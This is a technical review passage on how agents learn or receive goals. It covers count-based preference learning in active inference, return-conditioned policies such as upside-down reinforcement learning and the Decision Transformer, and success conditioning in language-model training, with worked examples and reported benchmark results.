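An agent can learn how likely each outcome is by keeping a count for every possible outcome and adding one whenever it sees that outcome. Its estimate of an outcome's probability is that outcome's count divided by the total. The agent starts with some counts that represent its prior, and the larger they are, the more slowly the estimate changes. The counts are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, and adding one per observation is the update Bayes' rule requires for that distribution.

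Active inference agents commonly learn the matrix A, which gives the probability of each outcome in each state, by counting. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, applied the same rule to the agent's preferences, C. Suppose an agent can see red or blue and starts with one count for each. If it then sees red eight times and blue twice, the counts become 9 and 3, so its preferences are 0.75 for red and 0.25 for blue. The rule only counts outcomes, so the preferences would be the same if red were an electric shock and blue were a meal.

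Junker and colleagues used an agent that prefers red in a blue world to show that C works as a desire. Under this rule, that agent would lose its preference. If its preferences of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue rested on counts of 9 and 1, eight sightings of blue would make it indifferent. After 80 sightings in total, it would prefer blue as strongly as it once preferred red.

In the two-option choice, suppose the agent tries each option ten times. It sees a payoff of 3 ten times, and payoffs of 4 and 0 five times each. Starting from one count for each payoff, its preferences become 0.48 for 3 and 0.26 each for 4 and 0. The agent now likes 0 as much as 4, because the fair coin produced them equally often. With the same scoring as before and a precision of 1, it gambles 52% of the time, and it would do the same if the prize were 400 instead of 4.

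The agent's choices also affect what it counts next. Suppose one lever always shows red, another always shows blue, and neither offers any information. At a precision of 1, the agent pulls the red lever with a probability equal to its preference for red, and each pull adds to the count of the color shown. This process is called Pólya's urn. If the agent starts with one count of each color, red's long-run share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early pulls have the most influence. At a precision of 2, an agent with counts of 9 for red and 3 for blue chooses red 90% of the time. At any precision above 1, the agent eventually pulls only one of the levers.

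### Holes and Frisbees

Sajid and colleagues tested their agents on a small version of Frozen Lake, a grid of nine squares. The agent starts in a corner, and one square contains a Frisbee and another a hole. Once the agent enters either square, it stays there and observes the same outcome until its 15 moves are up. An agent with a hand-coded strong preference for the Frisbee scored an average of 99.9 out of 100. An agent with flat preferences that it couldn't change scored 50, because it ended up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee.

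The researchers then removed the preferences and let the agent learn only the likelihood (the matrix A). Over 15 runs the agent explored efficiently. Its first route did not revisit any squares, and in later episodes it kept trying different routes.

In the next phase, Sajid and colleagues fixed the likelihood and let the agent learn its preferences, starting from one count for each outcome. They ran the simulation ten times for each of two kinds of outcome. In one, the agent met the hole first, kept observing itself there, and came to seek it out. They describe this agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In the other, the agent kept getting the Frisbee and came to seek that. When the agent learned the likelihood and its preferences together, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

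The lake had one hole and one Frisbee, but the agent observed the hole more often because it happened to reach the hole first and couldn't leave. These simulations are small and mostly illustrate what the rule implies, but they show how little experience is enough to establish a goal.

Sajid and colleagues don't regard the hole-seeking agent as a failure, because they say an active inference agent succeeds if it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviours, even if an observer finds them odd. They also argue that the outcomes an agent can achieve support its viability. This is plausible for an animal, since whatever it has seen often has at least not killed it. But falling into the hole does the simulated agent no lasting harm, because it returns to the start in the next episode. Its frequent visits to the hole are therefore no evidence that holes are safe.

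### Neutral tiles and grey walls

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extended the rule to neural-network agents. Its method, Pepper, first trains a world model and freezes it. After each episode, the agent adds what it encountered to its preference counts, multiplied by a learning rate. The counts cover hidden states in one version and, in another, a signal that would normally serve as the reward but here has no built-in value.

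On a larger frozen lake with a fixed map, the agents that learned preferences over states settled into a small area and grew more confident each episode that they preferred it. They explored more when the researchers kept changing the map, and most when it changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went back to repetitive behavior and headed for one of two locations regardless of the map. The agents that learned preferences over the reward signal tended to prefer neutral tiles, which covered most of the lake.

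In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, both versions learned to prefer looking at the grey walls. Agents that started next to a wall stayed there, which is very close to the dark room problem. Pepper's preferences adapt to whatever the agents see, so the agents can learn to stay in a dull place even though their planning objective still rewards information.

Sajid and colleagues suggest that a richer set of outcome categories would let agents develop more distinctive preferences. They also acknowledge that without a reward function, the designer loses the only clear means of controlling the agent, which makes Pepper unsuitable for applications such as autonomous vehicles.

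### The diner who loves spaghetti

Junker and colleagues object to the counting rule with the example of an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent can't read the menu, so it first tries every dish. It then orders at random and counts how often it has each one. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which raises the count further. Eventually it concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life.

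The counting rule ignores how the food tastes. People can often tell after one bite whether they like a dish, and they don't need repeated exposure to pain to dislike it. They also get tired of a dish they eat every night, whereas under the counting rule each plate makes the agent want the next one more. The rule doesn't help with Klein's contaminated water either, because a warning about the water doesn't change how often the agent has seen anyone drink it.

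A supporter could reply that a good taste is itself an outcome, so the agent can learn to prefer dishes that taste good. But if the agent also learns this preference by counting, it will come to prefer bad food after eating mostly bad food. To avoid this, it needs a liking for good tastes that doesn't depend on how often it encounters them, and that liking would function as a desire.

Junker and colleagues also argue that if the same evidence and the same rule update both preferences and beliefs, the two will converge, and it becomes hard to explain how the diner could like one thing and expect another. This is true in the long run but somewhat overstated, because C covers outcomes overall while A covers the outcomes in each state, so the two can differ for a while. Suppose the diner has preference counts of 90 for spaghetti and 10 for everything else, and moves to a town whose restaurant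 never serves spaghetti. If its beliefs about the new restaurant start with one count for spaghetti and one for everything else, then after eight dinners it gives spaghetti there a probability of 10%, while its preference for spaghetti is still 83%. The preference takes 80 such dinners to fall to 50%, and the quality of the new food has no effect on how fast it falls.

They conclude that active inference can't explain how people revise their desires independently of their beliefs if it keeps a single updating rule. Adding a separate way of learning value would explain this, but would make beliefs and desires two kinds of state, as Humeans say. They favour adding it, and suggest treating C as a placeholder until someone specifies the learning mechanism, which they expect to be non-Bayesian.

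### Other sources of preferences

Other work on active inference takes preferences from several sources, the simplest being the designer. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that researchers have paid "hardly any attention" to how to specify the preference distribution. They compare four distributions set by hand, which give the agent a strict or a looser goal, with or without intermediate goals.

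Another option is to treat the environment's existing reward as a log preference, though *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* warns that this works well only in well-engineered environments. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) instead learns preferences from expert behaviour, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. Experts are trying to achieve something, so the outcomes they often reach are evidence of what they want, unlike those an aimless agent often reaches.

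In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) keep frequency as the basis for preferences, but only for sensations on the agent's body. The agent learns how often it has had each pattern of these sensations and prefers the familiar ones. A separate, fixed distribution covers what it needs to survive. When a sticker appears on the simulated agent's left arm, the agent reaches for it with its right hand, although nobody has given it the goal of removing stickers. Familiarity is a sensible guide here because an unfamiliar touch often means that something is on the skin. The preference would still drift if the agent kept learning, so the agent would presumably get used to a sticker that stayed on long enough.

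Bodily need can change an agent's preferences regardless of how often it has seen something. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares two ways of making an agent attend to an urgent need, either by changing the precision of its bodily signals or by reweighting its preferences. Reweighting improved survival in layouts where the agent had been struggling but reduced it where the agent had been coping, apparently because it overcommitted the agent to one need. This method lets a hungry agent want food more without having seen more of it, though it isn't a rule for acquiring new preferences.

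Most of these proposals therefore take the second option in Junker and colleagues' dilemma. Kim and colleagues use counting only for preferences that can safely follow experience, and don't let it change the others. The original rule has no such limit, so the agent's goal drifts towards whatever is common in its experience, whether or not that is good for the agent or what its designer wanted.

### The four questions

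The goal is stored in the counts behind C, separately from the world model in A and B. The agent's built-in drive to seek information also helps shape the goal, because before the agent has any preferences, this drive determines where it goes and so what it counts first.

The agent updates its goal each time it sees an outcome, as it would update a belief. But the update depends only on how often each outcome occurs, so evidence that an outcome is harmful has no effect unless it also changes what the agent sees.

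An engineer can change the agent's goal by replacing the counts, without changing the world model. When the researchers removed the counts that Pepper had accumulated, the agents consistently explored. But a new goal is hard to keep in place. Eight sightings of blue cancelled the preference for red when the counts were 9 for red and 1 for blue. With counts of 900 and 100, the initial preference would be the same, but cancelling it would take 800 sightings. An engineer who wants the goal to last can start with very large counts, but the agent then hardly learns its preferences at all.

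The goal doesn't directly distort predictions, because the agent still calculates them from A and B. Like a fixed goal, though, it can affect what the agent learns. In Torresan and colleagues' grid world, intermediate goals gave the best performance but left the agent knowing less about how its actions changed its position. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* similarly finds that reweighting preferences changed the learned likelihood, although preferences never enter the learning rule. The agent visited a narrower range of bodily states, and its estimates for the states it rarely visited stayed close to the prior.

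## Upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers: predicting the action from the return

A return-conditioned policy stores no preferences, unlike an agent that builds them up by counting what it sees. Engineers train the policy to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. During training, this total is the reward the agent actually received, but when the policy runs, the user sets it to the total they want.

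### Rewards as commands

Most reinforcement learners predict reward from a state and an action. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the desired reward an input and the action the output. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. It takes a *command* made up of two numbers: the return the agent should collect and the *horizon*, the number of steps it has to collect it.

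The right action can depend on the horizon even in tiny problems. In one example, the first action gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the next step gives a reward of −1, and the second action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent told to collect a total reward of 1 in one step should take the second action, and an agent told to collect the same total in two steps should take the first.

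The model learns a *behaviour function*, which gives the probability of each action for a given state and command. In a small problem, one can compute it by counting segments, a segment being any stretch of a past episode:

B(a | s, return, horizon) = N(segments from s with that return and length that begin with a) / N(segments from s with that return and length)

This is a frequency in a record, and the formula doesn't maximise anything.

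The training examples come from whatever the agent happened to do. Suppose the agent was told to collect a reward of 100 in 20 steps and collected 12. The algorithm relabels the episode as an example of how to collect 12 in 20 steps. Every pair of start and end times in an episode gives such an example, so Schmidhuber calculates that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million of them. He also points out that, because the algorithm rewrites past commands to match what happened, the network "always acts as if its life so far has been perfect".

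Learning is then *supervised*, meaning that the model adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to a known right answer, here the action that the agent took. That answer stays fixed for each example, whereas a conventional value learner trains partly on its own changing estimates, which can make it unstable. Almost any supervised learner can be used, and *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) lists a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as an alternative to a neural network. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that removing the command leaves *behavioural cloning*, or plain imitation of the data.

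An agent given only commands it has already fulfilled is unlikely to improve. Schmidhuber suggests asking for twice the largest total reward so far. Srivastava and colleagues ask for less. Their algorithm keeps a fixed number of the best episodes in memory and, after each round of training, selects the top few. It sets the new horizon to their average length and draws the new desired return from between their average return and one standard deviation above it. If the agent meets the command, through generalisation or luck, the new episode enters the memory and the desired return in later commands rises.

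Srivastava and colleagues compared the method with standard algorithms on four simulated tasks, running each algorithm 20 times. In LunarLander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, every algorithm solved the task. The upside-down agent did about as well as DQN, a classic value-based method, and worse than A2C, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. It clearly outperformed both in a game based on Doom. With a swimming robot, it outperformed two of the three standard algorithms and matched the third. With a double pendulum, it learned much more slowly than the standard algorithms, and some runs failed.

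The researchers then withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode. The standard algorithms became unstable or very slow, or failed completely. The upside-down agent kept much of its performance, which makes sense because it learns from total rewards and doesn't need to know when each reward arrived.

They also gave a trained LunarLander agent commands for low, medium and high returns, and the returns it obtained correlated with the commands at about 0.98. This result depended on how the network received the command. Training gave very inconsistent results when the command was simply placed next to the state in the input, so the researchers let the command multiply other signals in the network to give it a stronger effect on the output. Presumably a network can often predict the action from the state alone, so training does little to make it use the command.

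### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, gave the idea its best-known form. They worked on *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets a fixed record of behaviour and can't try anything for itself. Their model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. They write each episode as

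R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, where R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

The quantity R̂ₜ is called the *return-to-go*. The researchers can calculate it for every step because they already know how each episode ended. The model sees the last few dozen steps at most and learns to predict each action from everything before it. For a discrete set of actions, training minimises

−Σ log π(aₜ | R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ)

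and for continuous actions it minimises the squared error. Chen and colleagues found that also training the model to predict states or returns didn't improve its performance.

To run the model, a user enters a starting state and a target return. The model produces an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target and repeats the loop until the episode ends.

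Suppose the agent makes the two-option choice twice, and the data come from someone who picked at random each time. With a target of 6, the agent takes the safe option, because only two safe choices add up to 6. It receives 3, the target drops to 3, and it takes the safe option again. A target of 7 requires one safe choice and one winning gamble, in either order. If the agent gambles first and loses, it still has a target of 7 with one choice left. No single choice in the data returns 7, so the agent's next action depends on how the network extrapolates.

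Chen and colleagues compared the model mainly with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method that gives low estimates to actions the data don't support. They trained on 1% of a large dataset, or 500,000 steps, for each of four Atari games, and scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100. On Breakout, the Decision Transformer averaged 267.5 against 211.1 for CQL, although its three runs varied widely. The two were close on Pong (106.1 and 111.9) and on Seaquest, where both scored under 3. On Qbert, CQL scored 104.2 and the Decision Transformer 15.4.

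The Decision Transformer did much better than CQL when actions had distant consequences. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room, and reach a door in the third, and it gets a reward only if it does all three. After training on 10,000 episodes of random behaviour, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. But a model that imitated only the successful episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time.

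### A small network often does as well

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, asked which parts of these methods matter. They replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers that sees only the current state and the target. The table gives average scores, calculated from the scores in the two papers, on nine simulated locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert level.

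| Method | Average score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| CQL, as originally published | 63.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| CQL, rerun on corrected datasets | 80.6 | Emmons and colleagues |
| Two-layer network with a target return | 71.7 | Emmons and colleagues |
| Imitating the best 10% of episodes | 74.0 | Emmons and colleagues |
| Imitating all episodes | 51.9 | Emmons and colleagues |

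The small network and imitation of the best episodes both come close to the Decision Transformer's performance. The Decision Transformer's advantage over CQL disappears once CQL runs on the corrected data. On these tasks, a target return seems to work mainly by selecting which behaviour to imitate. Chen and colleagues had noticed this themselves. On one set of tasks, their model averaged 56.1, while imitating the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7.

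The Atari results don't fit this account so well. With little data, imitating the top 10% scored only 2.5 on Pong against the Decision Transformer's 106.1, so the model had learned something useful from the weaker episodes. The Decision Transformer's score fell to 2.5 when it could see only the current step. Emmons and colleagues didn't test Atari, so their conclusion about small networks is safest for tasks like locomotion, where a short list of numbers describes the state.

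The results depended heavily on what the model was conditioned on. In one set of tasks, a four-legged robot must walk to a given place in a maze. A network given the place as its goal averaged 53.5, while the same kind of network given a target return averaged 25.6 and the Decision Transformer averaged 19.8. In a kitchen task that requires several steps, such as opening a microwave, the network given a goal state scored 54.0 and the one given a target return scored 1.0. Plain imitation, which uses no target, scored 51.5, so conditioning on a target return was far worse than using no target.

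### Who chooses the target

A return-conditioned policy represents p(action | state, return) for every return in its data. In the two-option choice, with data from someone who picked each option half the time, every episode that returned 3 began with the safe option, and every episode that returned 4 or 0 began with the gamble. The policy doesn't encode which return is better. A user who wants the agent to do badly can ask for 0, and the agent will gamble just as it does for a target of 4.

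So the target return has to come from outside the model. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual practice as setting the input to the maximum reward. Chen and colleagues set their targets by hand. They used an expert's return for most locomotion tasks, half of that for one task because its data contained lower returns, and about five times the best return in the data for two Atari games. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task. For one walking robot, a target of 100 produced a return of 70 and a target of 110 produced 105, because the data came from one mediocre and one expert policy and the network imitated one or the other. They describe choosing a target without testing it in the environment as an unsolved problem. The published scores therefore depend partly on the engineers' knowledge of the task.

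A model can also generate its own target return. Chen and colleagues tested this on finding the shortest path through a network of 20 points, training a model on 1,000 random walks to predict returns as well as actions. At each step, they multiplied the predicted probability of each return by the tenth power of a hand-written factor that favours short paths. They then sampled a return from the resulting distribution and used it as the target for the model's next action. The paths it produced were close to the shortest possible.

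Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues used a similar method in 2022 in their Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single model that plays dozens of Atari games. A fixed target return would be awkward because each game has its own scale of points. Instead, the model learns how likely each return is in a given situation, and they multiply each probability by an exponential that grows with the return. The model then predicts a return that an expert might achieve from that point and chooses its action based on that return.

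In the data for the two-option choice, a return of 3 has probability 0.5, and returns of 4 and 0 have probability 0.25 each. This method multiplies each probability by exp(return), giving weights of 10.0, 13.6 and 0.25, so the agent gambles 13.9 / 23.9 ≈ 58% of the time. Conditioning on an optimality variable gave the same 58% because it is the same calculation, since both methods weight each past outcome by the exponential of its reward. Without the exponential, the model would predict a typical return and imitate the typical player, who gambles half the time. The exponential makes the system aim for a high return, and Lee and colleagues chose it rather than deriving it from the data.

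### Mistaking luck for skill

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for what the model learns with unlimited data. If β is the policy that produced the data and g is the target return, then

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The model reweights the old behaviour by how much more often each action led to exactly the target than the old behaviour did overall. For a target of 4, the probability of gambling becomes 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1. The agent gambles every time and earns 2 on average, less than the 2.5 earned by the random choices it learned from. But its chance of getting a 4 rises from 25% to 50%. Daniel Russo's theorem on success conditioning, which the next section explains, is about this kind of improvement. With a target of 3, the agent always takes the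 safe option and earns 3.

The formula also shows that the policy in this example contains no information about the gamble's odds. The safe option never returns 4, so every 4 came from a gamble, and the model would learn the same three facts whether the gamble won 99% of the time or 1%. A target of 4 would be an excellent choice in the first case and a terrible one in the second, so nobody can tell from the policy alone which target to set.

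Sometimes no target makes the agent choose the best action every time. Suppose the gamble pays 3 or 0 and averages 1.5. With a target of 3, the agent gambles a third of the time and earns 2.5 on average, and with a target of 0, it always gambles. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a similar problem with three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. A third of the episodes that ended with exactly 1 came from a gamble that averages −2.5. A model that aims for 1 therefore chooses that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data or a larger model won't help.

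Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when a target is reliable. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if an agent that aims for it always achieves it. With unlimited data, this holds exactly when knowing that an episode met the goal reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded to the agent's actions:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal met)

A return of 4 in the two-option choice fails the test because a gamble has a 50% chance of winning, but a gamble that returned 4 is certain to have won. A return of 3 passes because the safe option has only one result. Levine's fixed-dynamics correction to control as inference assumes the same equality, whereas here it depends on the goal the user sets.

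The theorem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove says how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. It has three conditions:

- *Coverage.* At least a share α of the episodes in the data achieved the target.
- *Near-determinism.* After any action in any state, the chance that the environment does something other than its usual response is at most ε.
- *Consistency.* The target drops by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer's loop.

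If all three hold, then in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1,

target − average return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

In a fully deterministic environment ε is 0, so a target that equals the best possible return and occurs in the data gives the best possible policy. The guarantee weakens quickly with randomness. For ten steps, a 1% chance of a surprise at each step and a target that one episode in ten reached, the bound is 0.01 × 12 × 100 = 12. The largest possible return is only 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

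The true loss is often far below such a bound, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct cases that come close to it. In one, the first action always returns 0.99, and the second returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. An agent that aims for 1 always picks the second action. A target of 0.99 would fix this. In another case, every return is 0 or 1. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad one with probability 0.01, but the data collector took the good action only 1% of the time. Both actions have the same number of successes in the data, so an agent with a target of 1 chooses each half the time.

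Collecting new data doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose we apply the algorithm of Srivastava and colleagues to the two-option choice, starting with 100 random episodes and keeping the best 50, of which 25 returned 4 and 25 returned 3. The top few all returned 4, so the next command is 4 and the agent gambles. About half of the new episodes return 4 and replace the 3s in memory. After roughly 50 more tries, the memory contains only winning gambles, and the agent keeps earning 2 on average.

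Miroslav Štrupl and colleagues, including Schmidhuber and Srivastava, proved in 2022 that a version of upside-down reinforcement learning doesn't in general converge to the best policy in stochastic environments. They also gave a very simple environment in which it diverges. Their analysis leaves out errors from limited data and imperfect networks, so these failures come from the method itself.

The 2019 paper had already acknowledged that relabelled episodes only show how a command *can* come true. Srivastava and colleagues argue that many real problems are only mildly random, and that an agent can often recover from an unlucky step by reacting to what happened. This is reasonable for a robot that stumbles and regains its balance, but it doesn't help with a gamble whose result is final. Paster and colleagues add that the popular tests, Atari games and simulated locomotion, are deterministic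 or nearly so, so good scores on them are weak evidence of how these methods cope with luck.

### Returns that nobody has achieved

Determinism isn't always enough, because the data also have to contain episodes that reach the target return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic problem with four states in which the better of two routes requires an action that the data collector takes only one time in ten. For any moderate target, far more episodes reach it by the worse route than by the better one, so the agent prefers the worse route. The agent prefers the better route only when the target is above H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode, and fewer than one episode in 10^(H/2) achieves such a return. For episodes of 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion.

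*Dynamic programming*, a conventional method, needs much less data here. It applies the Bellman equation step by step, so the good steps can come from different episodes. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call combining them *stitching*. Suppose one recorded trip goes from home through the station to a dull town, and another goes from the office through the same station to the beach. Dynamic programming finds the way from home to the beach. The only trip from home in a return-conditioned policy's training data ends in the dull town, so a request at home for a day at the beach matches no example.

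Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data. But in the shortest-path problem, 15.8% of the paths that the Decision Transformer generated were new combinations of segments from its training data. In the mazes, which require recombining parts of poor routes, Emmons and colleagues found that a network given a goal position did as well as the dynamic programming methods. They suggest that positions help the network generalise, since nearby goals call for similar actions. These results don't contradict the theory, which concerns what is guaranteed, but they show that the network's generalisation sometimes makes up for what the data lack.

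### Asking for what the agent can control

A return depends on luck as well as skill, so the obvious fix is to condition on something that luck doesn't affect. In 2019, Schmidhuber proposed a version of this for random environments, replacing the actual reward in each training example with the *expected* reward of the action. In the two-option choice, every gamble would be labelled 2, whether it won or lost, and the safe option would be labelled 3. The highest target in the data would then be 3, which the safe option achieves. Schmidhuber notes that when transitions are random too, dynamic programming can estimate the expected totals, and that this "essentially adopts central aspects" of traditional reinforcement learning.

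Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, arrives at similar labels without dynamic programming. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, and a second network tries to predict the environment's next state with the help of the cluster label. The first network learns to make its labels useless for this prediction, but still informative about which actions the agent took. Episodes that differ only in luck should therefore end up in the same cluster.
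2. A further network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

They tested it on their gambling problem, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average on each is 1.0.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
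| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER fixes the failure it was designed for, and it also beats CQL in the two harder games. Its inventors chose the three tasks and used three runs for each, so the comparison with CQL is less certain than the comparison with plain return conditioning.

Mengjiao Yang and colleagues proposed a related method in 2022, the *dichotomy of control*. The policy conditions on a learned summary of the future, and a penalty during training removes any information about random rewards and transitions from the summary. When the agent acts, it samples several summaries, estimates the value of each and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate.

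A simpler change is to reword the command. Schmidhuber also describes commands to obtain *more than* a given reward. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a simple bandit problem and a pole-balancing task to follow commands about how the return should relate to a given number. In the two-option choice, a command for at least 3 leads the agent to gamble a third of the time, for an average of 2.67. This is better than asking for exactly 4, but the examples that satisfy the command still include the winning gambles and leave out the losing ones.

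The repairs that work all need an estimate of what an action achieves on average, which a conventional value function also provides. They therefore lose some of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive. But the user can still use one model to target different average returns, which a single value-maximising policy doesn't allow.

### The method in 2026

Later variants mostly aim to restore stitching. The Q-learning Decision Transformer replaces returns in the training data with value estimates from a conventional learner. The Elastic Decision Transformer varies how much of the past the model receives as input, so that after a poor start it doesn't just imitate the poor episodes that began the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these methods a chapter and lists stitching as "the central limitation". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*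 (Rawat, 2026) treats return-conditioned learning as a branch of offline reinforcement learning.

The Decision Transformer is still a common starting point for new work. *Decision Titan* (2026), which concerns long-term memory in offline learning, describes it as competitive on Atari and locomotion tasks and as avoiding many of the instabilities of value estimation. That assessment rests on the kind of nearly deterministic task that Paster and colleagues criticised. It supports using the method where actions have predictable results, but it does not resolve the problem with luck noted in 2022.

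### The four questions

The goal is an input to the model, the target return. No part of the model scores options against this target, because the model only predicts which action went with such a return in the past. The user chooses the target, or a rule sets it, such as asking for slightly more than the best return so far or the exponential weighting of returns in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. However, the model's parameters still contain an assumption about what counts as reward, because the returns in its training data came from a particular reward function.

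The agent doesn't revise its target in light of evidence while it acts. The program subtracts each reward from the target, but only to track how much of the original total remains. If an agent with a target of 8 makes the two-option choice twice and loses the first gamble, its target is still 8 when the most it can get is 4. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the commands do change between rounds of training, but only because a designer wrote a rule that bases them on the best returns so far. Under that rule, good results raise later targets.

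A user can change the goal by entering a different number, as the LunarLander agent showed. This works only for goals that can be expressed as a return and that resemble something in the data. If the gamble's prize fell from 4 to 2, an engineer would have to relabel the episodes and train the model again. It is also hard to separate what the system has learned about how the world works from what it has learned about the habits of whoever produced the data, because the formula for the policy multiplies the two together.

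Conditioning on a target return distorts predictions more than any of the earlier frameworks does. Plain conditioning on success put the chance of winning the gamble at 98%, and conditioning on a return of 4 puts it at 100%. A Decision Transformer that predicts only actions doesn't output this probability, but it chooses actions as if the win were certain. A model that also predicted outcomes would predict a certain win whenever the user asked for a 4. Relabelling with average returns removes the distortion, because a target of 2 or 3 then carries no information about how the coin will land.

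## Success conditioning, and its use in training language models

A return-conditioned policy takes its target as an input, so a user can change the target. Engineers often don't need that flexibility, because they know what counts as success and want the model to aim for it every time. Instead, they let the model make many attempts, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. This method, called success conditioning, is now a common step in building language models.

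### Bayes' rule for a policy

Imitating the successful episodes applies Bayes' rule to the old policy, as conditioning on a target return does, with success in place of the target. If π₀ is the old policy, Q(s, a) its success rate after taking action a in state s, and V(s) its average success rate from that state, the new policy is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that succeeds twice as often as the average becomes twice as likely.

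The payoffs in the two-option choice are amounts, so they first have to become successes and failures. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, scales each return to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the chance that the episode counts as a success. If we divide the payoffs by 4, a payoff of 3 counts as a success three times in four, a 4 always does and a 0 never does. The safe option then succeeds 75% of the time and the gamble 50%. An agent that picks each half the time succeeds 62.5% of the time. After one update, it picks the safe option with probability

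0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 0.6

and its success rate rises to 65%. Its average payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.6.

Success conditioning makes the agent gamble 40% of the time, whereas conditioning on Levine's optimality variable made it gamble 58% of the time with the same payoffs. Levine's method uses the exponential of the payoff, which gives a payoff of 4 more weight than its share of the average. Here the probability of success is the payoff divided by 4, so an action's success rate is proportional to its average payoff. Every successful gamble still paid 4, so the successful episodes make the coin look as if it always wins, but the new policy copies only the choice of action.

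### What the update optimises

Success conditioning contains no explicit search for a better policy, and it was unclear what problem it solved, if any. Russo proves that it exactly solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods look for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one, because they estimate improvement from the current policy's behaviour and the estimate becomes unreliable further away. The distance in this case is the chi-squared divergence,

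χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a | s) × ( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 )²

The limit on the distance comes from the data. Russo calls it *action-influence*:

I(s) = ( standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s) )²

The standard deviation is taken over the old policy's choice of action. Action-influence is large if the agent's choice strongly affects its success, and zero if every action works equally well. The success-conditioned policy has the highest estimated improvement of all policies whose total divergence from the old one is at most the total action-influence. Both totals weight each state by how often successful episodes visit it.

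Russo also proves that the relative improvement, the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old, and the action-influence are equal at every state. In the two-option choice, the success rates are 0.125 above and below their average of 0.625, so the action-influence is (0.125 / 0.625)² = 0.04. The divergence is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × (−0.2)² = 0.04, and the rise from 0.625 to 0.65 is a relative improvement of 0.04. Any policy that picked the safe option more than 60% of the time would be outside the trust region.

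In a longer task, the improvement in this identity is the agent's gain from changing only its next action and then following the old policy. Changing all its actions gains at least as much, so an exact update never makes the agent worse.

Success conditioning can, however, improve a policy very little. In Russo's example, an agent initially picks equally often between two options with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. One update raises the probability of picking the better option from 0.5 to 0.505, and the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. That is 1% of the way to the best possible rate, 0.505. The action-influence is only 0.0001, because knowing that the agent succeeded gives very little information about which option it picked.

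The chi-squared limit also restricts how much the method can increase the probability of rare actions. If the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 tries, a chi-squared limit of 0.04 allows a new policy to take it up to about 0.2% of the time. The same limit on KL(π ‖ π₀) would allow up to about 1.1%.

The identity lets engineers estimate the improvement with little extra work, by comparing the two models' probabilities on successful episodes they already have. But Russo proves his results only for exact conditioning, and he leaves open how well this estimate works in large-scale training.

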